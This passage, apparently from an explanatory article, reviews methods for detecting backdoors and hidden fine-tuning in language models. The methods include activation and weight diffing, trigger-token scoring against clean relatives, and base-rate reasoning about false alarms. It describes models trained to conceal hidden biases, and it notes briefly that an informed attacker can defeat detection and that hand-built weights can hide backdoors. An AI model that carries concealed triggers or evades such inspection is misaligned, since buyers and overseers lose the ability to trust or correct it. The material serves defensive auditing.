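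Comparing a model with its parent can also reveal what it learned in fine-tuning. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tested whether AI agents could work out the purpose of a model's fine-tuning. Agents that could see how the model's activations differed from its parent's, even on unrelated web text, were more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose as agents that could only question the two models. They were over 30 times better at identifying specific details. But each model was fine-tuned on a single narrow subject, and mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed these traces in the activations.

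Kocher and colleagues' method works better on mixed data. At each position in a set of ordinary texts, it compares the scores that the two models give to every possible next token, and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most. Tokens that appear on many of these lists probably relate to the fine-tuning. The researchers tested the method on a 70-billion-weight Llama model whose developers had given it 52 hidden biases and then trained it to conceal them. The method found words related to at least a third of the biases. For example, it found "chocolate", which matched a bias about adding chocolate to recipes. But the researchers had the full list of biases to compare with, and a buyer without that list would have to guess what "chocolate" meant.

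For the invoice model, a comparison with Heron would probably bring up words such as "invoice" and "approved", which honest training would also make more likely. A buyer therefore also needs to know what normal fine-tuning looks like. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measures how strongly the change in weights affects each token, then compares the result with about five clean derivatives of the same parent:

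standard score = (effect in suspect − average effect in clean models) / standard deviation in clean models

The figures below are invented:

| Token | Effect in suspect | Average in clean models | Standard deviation | Standard score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "total" | 9.0 | 8.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| "order" | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 10 |

"Total" has the larger effect, but only "order" is unusual. In Khilar's main tests, the highest-scoring token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" from 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model.

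Khilar's main tests used small models, with well under a billion weights, and an attacker who knew the method could defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger also didn't locate the backdoor, which still worked 97% of the time after Khilar restored all the examined weights to the parent's values. Khilar also cites mathematical work showing that someone who constructs a model's weights directly, instead of fine-tuning on bad data, can sometimes hide a backdoor that no practical inspection would detect.

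All these comparisons require the right parent model, and Khilar's also requires clean relatives. A good provenance record would identify both. If the record is missing, a test of descent can often suggest the parent.

Buyers can also compare models that aren't parent and child. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the comparison of internal features to models with different architectures, though two such models will differ in many ways unrelated to tampering. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found that asking a language model to describe the differences between two models' behaviour worked about as well as a method based on internal features. The wholesaler could try the language-model approach without the weights, but would still need prompts that contain the trigger.

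Screening the declared training data doesn't rule out hidden behaviour either. Balcells Obeso and colleagues showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misbehave.

### How far to trust an alarm

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms if backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a test catches 90% of backdoored models and raises a false alarm on 1% of clean ones. Out of 100,000 models:

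| | Number | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 100 | 90 |
| Clean models | 99,900 | 999 |

Only 90 of the 1,089 alarms, or about 8%, are correct. The one-in-1,000 rate is illustrative, since nobody knows how common backdoors are.

The false-alarm rate is uncertain too. Microsoft's scanner raised no alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would have about a 5% chance of the same result. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 clean models with no alarms. Reese and colleagues found that clean models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, that a detector may mistake for a backdoor. One clean Llama model nearly set off Microsoft's scanner because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

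False alarms matter less if the buyer can check them quickly. A scanner that recovers a phrase gives the hosting company something to test on a few hundred invoices. A high score alone could take weeks to investigate, or lead the company to reject a good model.

A reliable history also changes how likely an alarm is to be correct. Suppose the record shows that the model descends from the accounting firm's model, and an employee there has admitted tampering with training data. If this raises the chance of a backdoor before testing to one in ten, an alarm from the same test is right about 91% of the time. If the test raises no alarm, the chance of a backdoor is still about 1%, ten times the chance for an average model before any test.
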